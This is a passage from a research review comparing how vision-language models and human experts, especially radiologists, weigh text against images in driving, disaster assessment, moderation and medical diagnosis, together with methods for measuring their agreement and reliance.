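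People's scores fell by about a fifth when the images were degraded, while GPT-4o's barely changed. This suggests that people relied more on the images, although InternVL2's score on questions about the car itself fell by a quarter. The comparison is weak because people were tested on only 15 of the 200 scenes. The researchers also tried to avoid showing people the same scene under different kinds of damage, so scene difficulty may explain part of the drop. People answered the same kinds of multiple-choice question from the same kinds of image as the models, except that they were never given a black image. The participants were anonymous, and the study doesn't establish that they were expert drivers, so the results can't be treated as a comparison with experts.

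Telling the models about the damage often affected their answers more than the damage itself did. When the question mentioned the type of damage, GPT-4o's accuracy fell for 14 of the 15 types, mostly by 4 to 14 points. Some models replied that they couldn't tell what an object was doing because the camera had failed. Such replies lower the accuracy score, but a driver would want them if the image really was unusable.

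### Changing the weather and withholding evidence

Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026), in *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, made foggy, rainy and snowy versions of 24 clear daytime scenes. They asked six small open models yes-or-no questions, such as whether the driver should turn on the headlights. On average, the models changed 29% of their answers when the weather changed, ranging from 13% for Moondream to 39% for PaliGemma.

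The researchers see this as a sign of weak grounding, but some answers should stay the same. Snow, for example, doesn't change whether there is a traffic light ahead. The measure also counts wrong changes as well as right ones. To interpret the 29%, we would need to know how often the correct answer changed.

On the unedited scenes, Moondream was right on 80% of questions about night scenes but only 37% about clear days, largely because it said yes to precautions that weren't needed. SmolVLM said no too often. It was right on 86% of questions whose answer was no but only 44% of those whose answer was yes. Their overall accuracies of 60% and 67% don't show that Moondream would slow down unnecessarily while SmolVLM would miss hazards. Some errors also came from the wording of the question. When it included a negation, five of the six models scored between 37% and 52%, about as well as guessing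 or worse.

A program derived the correct answers from labels such as the weather and time of day, and no drivers answered the questions. A model's answer could therefore break the program's rule about when to overtake in rain and still match a driving instructor's answer.

Sometimes a model should decline to answer because the images don't show enough. For example, a single frame may show a car clearly without showing whether it is moving. Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, asked each question twice, once with enough camera views to answer it and once with a crucial view or moment missing. The strongest untrained baseline answered 67% of questions correctly when it had enough evidence. The figure fell to 22% when the baseline also had to abstain if evidence was missing and correctly mark everything in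 the images that the answer depended on.

The model could also fail on this measure by drawing a box in slightly the wrong place, so the 22% score doesn't mean it answered without evidence in every other case. Training on matched pairs raised Gemma-4-12B's score on the same measure to 63%, nearly three times its starting level. This is encouraging, but the test pairs were built in the same way as the training pairs, so the model may partly have learned how this benchmark removes evidence. Human reviewers checked borderline cases, which helps validate the labels but doesn't show how often a driver would abstain.

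### Steering the car

Some models output a path for the car instead of an answer. In *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, He, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the camera image from one such model, Impromptu-VLA, but kept the text prompt describing the car's state and its last three seconds of driving. On recorded drives, the average error of its predicted path rose only from 31 to 33 centimetres. Heavy reliance on text is reasonable here, because a car's position in three seconds depends mostly on how it is already moving.

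A simulator in which the car has to react to hazards is a better test of whether the image matters. Removing the image in this setting lowered the safety score by 15%. In one run, the model slowed for a stationary car when it had the image and kept driving when it didn't. Even the 15% drop is hard to interpret, because the car collided in 77% of runs with a clear image, and shuffling large blocks of the image raised the safety score by 8%. He and colleagues suggest that the scrambled scene made the model more cautious, but random variation could also explain the increase.

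*AppleVLM* (2026) reports a driving score of 59.2 for a model with all its inputs and 2.6 with language alone. The language-only version lacks the camera, the laser scanner and the planning input. Removing only the camera lowered the score to 29.8, and removing only the language lowered it to 31.9, so the model needed both. Averages like these can hide large effects on individual routes. In *BLUE*, Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that language matters on only a small fraction of routes, where it can greatly help or harm. But their model generates the language itself, so the result is weak evidence of how it would treat a passenger's instructions.

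In driving, the closest equivalent to a misleading referral note is an unsafe instruction. In *SafeDriveVLA*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 150 simulated routes on which an instruction arrives just as following it becomes dangerous, such as a request to change lanes when another car is in the way. A driver can accept that the passenger wants to change lanes and still wait for a gap, so she doesn't have to choose between believing the instruction and believing what she sees on the road.

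A model that ignored every instruction would do well on these routes, so the researchers also tested models on empty roads where every instruction was safe. An earlier model, SimLingo, completed none of the lane changes it was told to make there, so its apparent caution elsewhere could partly be an inability to follow instructions. The researchers trained their own model to decide first whether to follow an instruction, follow it cautiously or override it. Collisions under unsafe instructions fell from 60 with the best version of SimLingo to 38 with the new model, which also followed safe instructions more often.

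That is better than giving language less weight, which would have reduced both kinds of compliance. But the "expert" driving used to train the model shows what to do on the road, not how experienced drivers respond to these unsafe instructions. The collision figures measure safety and not whether the model weighs instructions as a human driver would.

### Damage after a disaster

In damage assessment, the experts are building inspectors and analysts trained to grade damage from images. Whether they should trust an image or a written report depends on the damage and on who wrote the report. A satellite image can show a missing roof but not a cracked wall on the ground floor. If an engineer has been inside a building and reports that it is unsafe, her report should usually outweigh an image of an intact roof, but a secondhand message from across town should not.

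The available results mostly concern whether adding text improves a model's accuracy. *DamageArbiter* (2026) describes an earlier study of street-view images with captions written by ChatGPT. A model that used both had a macro-F1 score of 0.61, compared with 0.57 for images alone and 0.52 for text alone. Macro-F1 gives each damage category equal weight. If ChatGPT wrote the captions from the same images, they were a second reading of the same evidence. Such captions can help a model that interprets images poorly, but they can't add what an inspector would find inside a building.

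*Automated Wildfire Damage Assessment from Multi view Ground level Imagery* (2025) describes a more relevant approach, in which researchers turned tables of data into text and combined it with images. The resulting model had an F1 score of 0.77, higher than models trained on either source alone. Records can contain facts that a photograph doesn't show, so one would expect an ideal observer to gain from combining them too.

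Both results compare models with other models. Neither shows how models respond when a report contradicts an image, or what a trained analyst would conclude from the two, so they don't show whether models and analysts agree. Data for testing this are also hard to find. *DisasterInsight* (Tehrani et al., 2026) compares datasets and lists CrisisMMD as having both images and text but only partial damage labels, and CrisisFACTS as having only text. A useful test would give analysts and models the same satellite image with an inspector's report, then replace the report with one on a different building.

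### Memes and trained moderators

A meme's meaning often depends on its text and image together, so it often makes no sense to ask which deserves more trust. "They belong in a cage" is harmless under a picture of parrots and hateful under a picture of refugees. A moderator who saw only the words or only the picture couldn't tell whether the meme was hateful.

Facebook designed its Hateful Memes dataset, released in 2020, to prevent models from doing well just by learning which words or pictures tend to appear in hateful memes. For many hateful memes, the dataset includes a harmless version with a different picture or different words.

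A rule that scores the text and the picture separately and adds the scores also can't correctly classify some sets of memes, whatever its weights. Suppose there are two captions, "They belong in a cage" and "Welcome to the neighbourhood", and two pictures, one of a refugee family and one of Klansmen burning a cross. The first caption is hateful only with the family. The second is friendly with the family but a threat with the Klansmen. Together, the two hateful memes contain the same captions and pictures as the two harmless ones, so each pair has the same total score. No threshold can therefore separate the hateful memes from the harmless ones.

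Barua and colleagues found that an additive equation predicted small VLMs well on documents and photographs. In those tasks, the meaning of one source didn't have to depend on the other, so we can't infer from this result how the same models would handle memes.

In content moderation, the relevant experts are moderators trained to apply a written policy. Two moderators could understand a meme in the same way and still disagree about whether the policy forbids it. A fair comparison would give models and moderators the same policy and any context the moderators normally see, such as who posted the meme. The driving and damage assessment studies provide no evidence about whether current VLMs agree with trained moderators.

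### When a model judges other models

Developers also use VLMs to grade other VLMs' answers. Unlike the text-only grader in DriveBench, these graders can check an answer against the image. They should use the image to settle factual questions, since the answers are only claims about it.

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether VLM judges, given a question, an image and two answers, chose the answer that human annotators preferred. On one benchmark, GPT-4o agreed with the annotators 66.5% of the time with the image and 65.5% without it. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 66.9% and 64.9%.

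The judges tended to choose whichever answer contained more detail, which the researchers call informativeness bias. In one example, a judge compared two answers to a question about a park's name. It rejected the correct answer, that the image doesn't show the name, and chose one with an invented name that was supposedly written on a bench. Yet when the researchers asked the same model the question directly, it answered that the name couldn't be determined from the image.

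GPT-4o chose the more informative answer in 85% of cases where the annotators preferred it and in 74% of cases where they preferred the less informative one. Its choice therefore depended only slightly on which answer the annotators thought was better.

This habit works well on average because annotators preferred the more informative answer in 68% of cases. A judge that always chose the more informative answer would score 68%, slightly better than GPT-4o, without looking at the image. As with medical notes, the problem doesn't show up in an ordinary test score.

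Longer answers tend to be more informative, but length explains only part of the effect. When Zou and colleagues used pairs of similar length, the gap between GPT-4o's two agreement rates fell from 59 to 45 points. GPT-4o also judged which answers were more informative, so the measure may partly reflect its own preferences. Those preferences can't fully explain the effect, because Gemini 2.5 Flash had a 41-point gap on the same benchmark before the researchers controlled for length.

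The annotators saw the same questions, images and answers as the judges, but the study treats their preferences as correct, so their own informativeness bias is zero by definition. A second group of annotators would probably disagree with the first on some pairs, perhaps more often when the first group preferred the less detailed answer. The original annotators also weren't experts in a high-stakes field, so the study shows a gap between VLM judges and human preferences, not between VLMs and experts.

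The researchers reduced the bias by making the judge correct both answers against the image before choosing between them. This required an extra pass through the model and raised GPT-4o's overall agreement to 76%. When the less informative answer was the preferred one, its agreement rose from 26% to 45%, so it still chose the wrong answer in more than half of these cases.

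## What happens when experts decide with a model's help

A VLM can help a radiologist without being right every time, but it must be right on cases she would get wrong, and she must recognise when it is. A model that weighs text and images exactly as she does may agree with her often but help her very little, because the same misleading note leads both to the same error.

### Two readers who make the same mistakes

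Suppose a radiologist and a model each miss 10% of findings. If their errors are independent, both miss the same finding 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). More generally, two readers who each miss a share m of findings, with a correlation of ρ between their errors, both miss

m² + ρm(1 − m)

If the radiologist and the model each miss 10% of findings, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both miss the same finding in 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%, of cases. The model then catches 45% of the findings that the radiologist misses, compared with 90% when their errors are independent.

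Misleading notes can produce such a correlation on their own. Suppose one in ten patients with the finding has a falsely reassuring note, and each reader misses 55% of the findings in these patients and 5% in the others. Each reader still misses 10% overall, but both now miss the same 3.25% of findings, so their misses have a correlation of 0.25. A model that never saw the notes could miss 30% of findings at random and still be a slightly better second reader, because it and the first reader would both miss only 3%.

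This arithmetic assumes that someone acts whenever either reader reports a finding, which also leads to more false alarms. If each reader raises a false alarm on 10% of healthy patients, at least one of them does so for 19% of these patients when their errors are independent, and for 14.5% when the correlation is 0.5. In practice, the radiologist has to decide whether to accept the model's reading when it differs from her own, so the benefit depends on how well she does that.

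### Radiologists with a history, an AI prediction or both

The best evidence comes from *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), first released in 2023. In the study, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients. The researchers randomly varied what the radiologists had besides the X-ray: the clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), an AI's predictions, both, or neither.

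The AI was CheXpert, a classifier rather than a VLM. It receives only the X-ray and gives a probability for each finding. The radiologists knew this and saw 50 examples of its output before they started.

Most of the radiologists read different patients in each condition. But 33 read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient, and another 35 read 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. These repeated readings show how much each radiologist changes her answer about a patient when she gets the prediction. Few studies of experts measure this.

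Agarwal and colleagues compared each radiologist's probabilities with the averaged opinion of five chest specialists. Seeing the clinical history brought radiologists 4% closer to the specialists' average. Seeing the AI's predictions brought them no closer on average, with or without the history, even though it moved them 18% closer to the AI and the AI was more accurate than 78% of them.

Gains and losses cancel out in the average. AI predictions improved radiologists' accuracy when the predicted probability of a finding was very low, and reduced it when the probability was intermediate. They also helped radiologists who were unsure and harmed the accuracy of those who had confidently ruled a finding out. A radiologist who combined the evidence correctly would not lose accuracy in any of these groups, because she could ignore uninformative predictions.

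To explain the losses, the researchers fitted an equation much like the one that Barua and colleagues fitted to VLMs:

log-odds with the AI = b × log likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction + d × the radiologist's own log-odds

Both weights would be 1 for an ideal observer. The estimates were 0.26 for b, the weight on the AI's evidence, and 0.88 for d, the weight on the radiologists' own evidence, so they gave the AI's far too little weight by comparison. In the best-fitting version of the equation, they also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same film.

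An invented case shows how the second mistake does harm. A finding is present in 10% of patients. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance at 30%. The AI's prediction, based on the same shadow, is also 30%. If that prediction adds no new information, she should stay at 30%. But taken on its own, a prediction of 30% raises the odds almost fourfold from the 10% base rate, and with the fitted weights she moves to 40%. The median radiologist in the study regarded a false alarm as half as bad as a miss, which means recommending follow-up when the chance is above about 33%. If she uses that threshold, the AI's prediction would lead her to recommend follow-up when she otherwise would not.

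Her distrust of the AI limits the error here. With both weights at 1, her estimate would have been 62%. Training radiologists to trust an accurate AI more could therefore make their estimates worse in cases like this one, unless they also learned to allow for the overlap.

Agarwal and colleagues sorted readings by whether the mistaken assumption of independence should help or hurt. In 25% of readings, it led to an update in the right direction that was not too large, and the AI brought radiologists 0.095 closer to the panel on the probability scale. In 23%, it led to an update in the wrong direction, and the AI moved them 0.042 further from the panel. In the other 52%, the theory makes no clear prediction, and they moved 0.032 further away. Weighted by frequency, these effects almost cancel.

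The panel is a weak point of the study. The five specialists saw the clinical history as well as the film, so if the history misled both them and the participants, the participants' error would count as an improvement. The results held up under several other reference standards, but these also relied on radiologists' opinions.

The researchers also worked out whether each case should go to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. For one common finding, airspace opacity, the best policy involves a radiologist in about half of cases even when a miss is extremely harmful, and in most of those the radiologist doesn't see the prediction. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, they should see it much more often. Agarwal and colleagues caution that the result may not hold for generative AI, which can give reasons as well as probabilities.

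### Following a wrong suggestion

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over other evidence. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to categories on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast findings. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, presented as an AI's. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, which built up trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) gives the sizes of the three groups of radiologists.

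| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If these averages apply to the 40 test mammograms, the inexperienced radiologists got about 62% right and the very experienced about 71%. A radiologist who accepted every suggestion from the tool would have got 70% right. The inexperienced radiologists therefore did worse than the tool they were supposed to check, because they followed many of its mistakes and overruled some of its correct answers.

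The drop in the last column is not all due to the suggestion. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers acknowledged that they didn't compare these results with readings done without the AI. Some of the 12 mammograms may have been hard to classify anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?* also notes that the AI was simulated. The experiment therefore measures how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from an AI, and the percentages may not apply to a real product.

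*Automation bias in action*, a later experiment by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, included the missing comparison. It tracked the eyes of ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity was 39%, compared with 71% unaided, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

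On healthy patients for whom the AI raised a false alarm, the readers' specificity rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it. Both changes could have come from readers being more reluctant to call anything suspicious in the second round. The display may have encouraged this, because it marked any region scoring at least 10 out of 100, and a low score next to a worrying shadow can be reassuring. In one normal case, where the AI's highest score was 35 out of 100, six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without the AI and two did with it.

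The readers also looked at the missed cancers slightly less. Their fixation rate fell from 0.47 to 0.44 per second, and their average fixation shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. These averages cover whole cases, so the change at the site of the cancer could be bigger, but the measured changes seem too small to explain a 32-point drop. Readers may often have looked at the cancer and dismissed it.

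Experience protected readers more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, where nine readers looked for bulging arteries in the brain. On scans where the AI gave a false alarm, inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without the AI's help and 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Junior doctors are therefore probably the most likely to be misled by the AI, though with 30 readings per group the sizes of these effects are very uncertain.

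These results and Agarwal and colleagues' finding that radiologists trust AI too little can both be true, because someone who gives advice too little weight overall will still sometimes follow it when it is wrong. After ten correct suggestions, a radiologist also has good reason to trust the eleventh. As with models that follow a swapped note, following a wrong suggestion shows reliance, but not necessarily too much of it. AI support can help when it is mostly right. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support and spent more of their time looking at suspicious areas.

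RSNA lists possible safeguards, including showing the AI's confidence, teaching users how it reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. Showing confidence isn't enough by itself, because when Agarwal and colleagues gave radiologists the AI's probabilities, the harm came from the uncertain ones.

### Doctors who use vision-language models

Few trials have tested doctors with a VLM. In *Do Multimodal Vision-Language Models Enhance the Medical Diagnostic Process?*, Eauchai, Otálora González and colleagues (2026) reviewed 18 studies of models that diagnose patients from images and clinical text. They rated the evaluation in 13 studies as at high risk of bias. Only one study compared doctors with and without a model's help.

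That study was a randomised trial of EyeFM, a VLM built for eye care, with 668 patients. Ophthalmologists who saw the model's suggestions before settling on a diagnosis were right in 92.2% of cases, against 75.4% for those who worked without it, so they made about two thirds fewer errors. But we can't tell from these figures whether the doctors corrected the model's mistakes or followed a model that was more accurate than they were, which matters in a clinic where the model is less accurate.

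The review excluded studies of report writing, where a VLM drafts a report and a radiologist edits it. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two junior radiologists independently reported on each of 296 patients at three Chinese hospitals. One edited a draft by Janus-Pro-CXR, a small VLM adapted to chest X-rays, and the other wrote without a draft. The draft cut the average time from 148 to 121 seconds and raised the average quality score from 4.12 to 4.36. At least three of the expert evaluators preferred the edited draft to a junior radiologist's own report in 54% of cases, but preferred the unedited draft to such a report in only 30%. The editing therefore probably improved the drafts a good deal.

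Other studies also found time savings. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* compared 23,960 examinations, half of them read with a draft, and found that drafts were associated with more efficient documentation. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, three radiologists reported 50 films with and without suggestions from a VLM. They wrote 8% faster with the suggestions, though the difference could be due to chance, and report quality didn't change. The radiologists who accepted the most suggestions saved the most time, up to 27%, either because the suggestions were good or possibly because these radiologists had stopped checking them.

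A radiologist who starts from a model's draft report is in the same position as the models to which Lee and colleagues gave a preliminary note. In *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, reviewers found invented content in 5.4% of reports by MedGemma, 12.3% by MedVersa and 17.4% by MAIRA-2, but in only 0.3% by AIRead. A radiologist who edits 50 drafts a day would see about six drafts with invented content a day with MedVersa and roughly one a week with AIRead. The rarer errors do less harm in total, but each may be harder to catch because a radiologist who has seen no mistakes all week has little reason to look for one.

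The outcomes reported from these trials cover accuracy, report quality, preference and time, but not how much the model relies on images versus text. A trial could therefore show that a VLM helps doctors without showing whether its advice came from the image or repeated what they could already read in the notes.

### Imitate the expert or complement her?

One could argue that a model should weigh text and images as experts do. A radiologist who knows that the model uses a patient's history much as she would can predict when a vague or mistaken note will mislead it, and can check its reasoning step by step. The model would also benefit from good notes, since the history was the only addition that improved radiologists' performance in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues.

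The case for predictability is still mostly theoretical. No trial described here tested whether doctors can tell when a model has followed a note. Bai and colleagues' results suggest that a model's writing style won't help doctors tell, because a model can write like a radiologist without weighing evidence as a radiologist does. In a separate test on older cases, evaluators could hardly distinguish the model's reports from published ones by their style, but at least three of them preferred the model's version in only 15% of cases.

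The opposite view is that a model should rely more on the image, so that it catches what a radiologist might miss because of a misleading note. This would help because two readers who tend to make the same errors are less likely to catch each other's. The finding that radiologists treat an AI's prediction as independent of their own reading also supports this view. If the model relies on the same notes as the radiologist, she will take its agreement as confirmation even when both conclusions came only from the notes.

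However, leaving out the text doesn't make a model's predictions independent of radiologists' readings. CheXpert was given no patient histories, but its predictions still correlated with the radiologists' readings among patients with the same diagnosis. This may be because the same films are often hard for different readers.

The radiologist also has to give the model's estimate enough weight. Suppose a reassuring note has led her to put the chance of a finding at 5%, and a model that reads only the film estimates 70%. If the finding is present in 10% of patients and the two opinions are independent, she should now be at about 52%. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, she would move only to 14%. That is well below the point at which their median radiologist would recommend follow-up, so the patient would go home even if the model was right.

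Which approach is better depends partly on who makes the decision. When a model decides alone, as it would for many cases under the policy that Agarwal and colleagues calculated, nobody else will consider the patient's history. The model should therefore give the history as much weight as improves the decision, even if an expert would weigh it differently. When the model is a second reader for a radiologist who already has the history, using it again adds less and makes shared mistakes more likely.

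A VLM could do both jobs by giving one answer from the film alone and another from the film and the note. If the two differed, the radiologist would know that the note had changed the model's answer, and could look at the film again. If they agreed, she would have to remember that they weren't independent, because both came from one model reading one film. The radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues were bad at allowing for this kind of overlap.

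## How to measure a model's agreement with experts

A developer who wants a model to imitate a radiologist, or to catch her mistakes, has to measure how alike the two are. Comparing their accuracy isn't enough, because two readers who each get 80% of cases right could make all the same mistakes or none of the same ones. Raw agreement, the share of cases on which they give the same answer, isn't enough either, because accurate readers agree on most cases just by both being right.

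Raw agreement also doesn't show which kinds of cases experts and the model disagree on. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) studied radiologists using an AI tool that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists agreed with 97% of the tool's negative results but only 84% of its positive ones. If the tool flagged 10% of scans, overall agreement would be about 96%, even though the radiologists rejected 16% of the flags.

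They also had the tool's results when they decided. They rejected 30% of its flags at first but only 12% by the second year, perhaps because they had come to trust it more. To measure how closely a model agrees with an expert, researchers need to record the expert's answer before she sees the model's.

### Error consistency

Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

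In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) apply this formula to whether each answer is right, instead of to the answers themselves, and call the result error consistency. Two readers then agree on a case if both are right or both are wrong. For readers with accuracies p₁ and p₂, chance agreement is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Suppose an expert and a model read the same 100 cases:

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
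|---|---|---|---|
| Expert right | 70 | 15 | 85 |
| Expert wrong | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

Observed agreement is 0.80. Chance agreement is 0.85 × 0.75 + 0.15 × 0.25, or 0.675, so kappa is 0.125/0.325, or about 0.38. Both are wrong on 10 cases, compared with about 4 if their errors were independent.

Kappa calculated on the answers themselves would be higher. If these are yes-or-no questions and both readers say yes about half the time, chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is 0.60. This kappa includes agreement that arises because both readers tend to give the correct answer, while error consistency measures only whether they find the same cases hard. With more than two possible answers, error consistency also counts different mistakes as a match, for example when the expert calls a pneumonia heart failure and the model calls it cancer. Both numbers are worth reporting.

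A difference in accuracy between two readers limits their error consistency. If one is right on 85% of cases and the other on 75%, then on at least 10% of cases one is right and the other wrong, so their error consistency, measured by kappa, can't exceed 0.69. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) point out in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that a reader who never errs has an error consistency of 0 with anyone who does.

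When two readers are equally accurate, kappa can be interpreted as the share of cases on which one seems to copy the other's success or failure, assuming she answers independently on the rest. Kappa then equals ρ, the correlation between errors used earlier to calculate how often two readers miss the same finding. When their accuracies differ, the share must be adjusted. In the example, the model behaves as if it copied the expert's success or failure on 49% of cases.

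Klein and colleagues recommend using cases that people get right only half the time, to remove the effect of the model's accuracy. That makes sense for comparing theories of vision, but we would learn little about ordinary patients from films that radiologists misread half the time.

Even if a model makes errors similar to an expert's, it may reason differently. Geirhos and colleagues compare this to two sorting algorithms that take different steps but always produce the same list. For example, a radiologist reading an X-ray might miss a mild pneumonia because the shadow is faint, while a model relying on the doctor's note might miss it because doctors write vaguer notes about mild cases.

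Low consistency is also harder to interpret than Geirhos and colleagues suggest. They take a score of zero to mean that two readers use different strategies. But readers with the same strategy would also score zero if every case were equally hard and their errors came from momentary lapses.

### The ceiling set by other experts

A kappa of 0.38 is hard to interpret without knowing what two experts would score. On the 200 balanced cases in the study by Lotfinia and colleagues, Nguyen's and Adams's answers had a kappa of 0.620. But their accuracies and rate of agreement imply that both were wrong on 13 cases, compared with about 5 expected by chance, so their error consistency was only about 0.30.

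Three radiologists also read the 80 hard cases, and agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.268. The correct answer was always yes in that set, so agreement on answers is the same as agreement on correctness. The ceiling is therefore near 0.3 in both sets. A developer who aimed for 0.8 on such cases would need a model to agree with a radiologist much more closely than other radiologists do.

These estimates are rough. With 200 cases, the 95% interval around 0.30 runs from about 0.13 to 0.46. Some of the 13 shared errors may also be cases where both radiologists were right and the label was wrong.

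Geirhos and colleagues found that people agreed well beyond chance on which pictures of objects were hard, but agreement between people and image classifiers of the time was close to zero in two of the three experiments with altered pictures. Differences in accuracy can explain part of such a gap. On silhouettes, people averaged 75% and the classifiers 54%, which limits kappa between them to about 0.56, whereas two people at 75% could reach 1. Klein and colleagues reanalysed later data of this kind and still found the general gap between people and machines, but many of the differences between models were not significant.

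Researchers should compare the model with each expert separately, just as they compare the experts with each other. Comparing it with the experts' majority vote is a different test, because voting cancels some individual mistakes. On the 80 hard cases, the majority answer was right 76.3% of the time, more often than two of the three radiologists were.

### Measuring reliance

Error consistency doesn't show whether a reader used the text or the image. The most direct way to find out is to ask for a probability, replace one input and ask again. Suppose a new note raises a radiologist's estimate from 20% to 50% and a model's from 20% to 80%. In log-odds, the radiologist's estimate rises by 1.39 and the model's by 2.77, so the note affects the model twice as much.

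Probabilities reveal more than swap, occlusion or negative flip rates, which count only changed answers. A reader who goes from 5% to 45% has moved much further than one who goes from 45% to 55%, but only the second changes her answer. Some readings should repeat the same note as a control.

Researchers can also fit the cue-combination equation to each reader, as Barua and colleagues did with models. Agarwal and colleagues fitted a similar equation to radiologists who saw an AI's predictions, so the approach works with people. But it needs a lot of data. On each of their two larger datasets, Barua and colleagues fitted a model's weights to 7,700 measurements (700 cases under 11 conditions). A study of radiologists would have to pool readers or accept rough estimates.

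The equation should also include a weight for the prior. Barua and colleagues normally fixed this weight at 1, but when they estimated it for Qwen3.5-4B, they got 0.53–0.66. A radiologist might similarly give little weight to how common a disease is once she has a film in front of her.

A third approach divides the credit for an answer among the inputs. Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, do this with Shapley values, which come from game theory and average an input's effect over every order in which the inputs could arrive. Suppose a model gives pneumonia these probabilities:

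| Inputs | Probability of pneumonia |
|---|---|
| Neither | 20% |
| Note only | 50% |
| Film only | 40% |
| Both | 90% |

The note adds 30 points if it comes first and 50 if it comes after the film, an average of 40. The film adds 20 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes after the note, an average of 30. The two averages add up to the full 70-point rise, so the text's share is 40/70, or 57%.

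MM-SHAP performs this calculation for every piece of text and every image patch, using a random sample of the possible combinations. It then adds up the absolute values for each modality. The score doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, so it can show that a model used a film but misread it. Measuring how much accuracy drops without the film would miss this if the model is wrong both with and without it.

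Accuracy also fails to show whether a model uses the image when the task is to judge whether the text and image match. A model that detects the mismatch between a caption about a cat and a picture of a dog may also answer "no match" when the picture is missing. Removing the picture then doesn't lower its accuracy, even though the model used the picture when it was there. The same problem would affect any test in which models flag notes that belong to another patient.

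Parcalabescu and Frank used MM-SHAP to test six older models. CLIP used text and images about equally, LXMERT relied more on images, and the ALBEF models relied more on text. The text and image shares are easy to overinterpret because MM-SHAP ignores whether a contribution raises or lowers the probability. If "fever" raises the probability by 20 points and "lungs clear" lowers it by 20, MM-SHAP counts 40 points of text contribution, although the note has no net effect. A text share of 57% is also not a sign of bias in itself.

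MM-SHAP needs hundreds of partly hidden inputs, too many to show a radiologist. But if the note and the film are each shown or hidden as a whole, as in the table above, four conditions are enough. Researchers could then calculate the same shares for radiologists and models.

### Gaze and attention maps

Some researchers compare a model's predicted gaze with radiologists' actual gaze. *Seeing Through Experts Eyes* (2026) does this for GazeX, a vision-language model trained on radiologists' eye movements. The researchers turned both kinds of gaze data into smooth maps and measured how similar the maps were, where 1 means the same pattern. GazeX's maps scored 0.89 against those of each of two radiologists, and the two radiologists' maps scored 0.94 against each other.

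That is close, but the radiologists all spent most of their time looking at the centre of the chest, so a map of their average gaze might score almost as well without using the patient's film. Comparing each map with a radiologist's map for a different patient would give a fairer baseline.

Developers can also train models for this similarity. *Seeing Like Radiologists* (2026) reports that CoGaze, which learns from radiologists' gaze, produces heatmaps that match where radiologists look. For a collapsed lung, it attends mainly to the edges and top of the lung. Air usually collects there, but a model that attended to those places on every X-ray would produce the same heatmap.

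Gaze tracking can show that a radiologist never looked directly at part of a film, but it can't show that what she did look at determined her answer. In the mammography experiment by Taib and colleagues, readers may often have looked at a cancer and dismissed it. A model's attention maps have a similar weakness, and Parcalabescu and Frank note that researchers dispute whether high attention means high importance. Looking time is an even worse guide to how much weight a radiologist gives to text, because she can read the word "pneumonia" in half a second, study the film for a minute and still base her answer on the word.

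### A protocol for experts and models

A proper comparison would give experts and models the same cases in four forms: the film alone, the note alone, the film with the same patient's note, and the film with another patient's note. The notes should contain only clinical history, because a report on the film would repeat the film's evidence. The mismatched notes should come from patients chosen at random. If half the patients have pneumonia, about half of the mismatched notes will come from someone with the opposite diagnosis.

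The two single-input conditions, film alone and note alone, show which cases are real conflicts for each reader. A note about pneumonia doesn't contradict a shadow on the film if the reader never noticed the shadow. A case should count as a conflict for a reader only if her answers in the two conditions differ.

Readers also need to know how reliable the notes are. In one block, the instructions could truthfully state that half the notes belong to the patient, and in another that 19 in 20 do. Suppose half the patients in the set have pneumonia, and a particular history occurs in 40% of those with pneumonia and 10% of those without it. If a reader puts the chance of pneumonia at 30% from the film alone and the note reports that history, an ideal observer would raise the estimate to 61% in the reliable block and 44% in the unreliable one. A reader who gave the same answer in both blocks would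 be ignoring the stated reliability.

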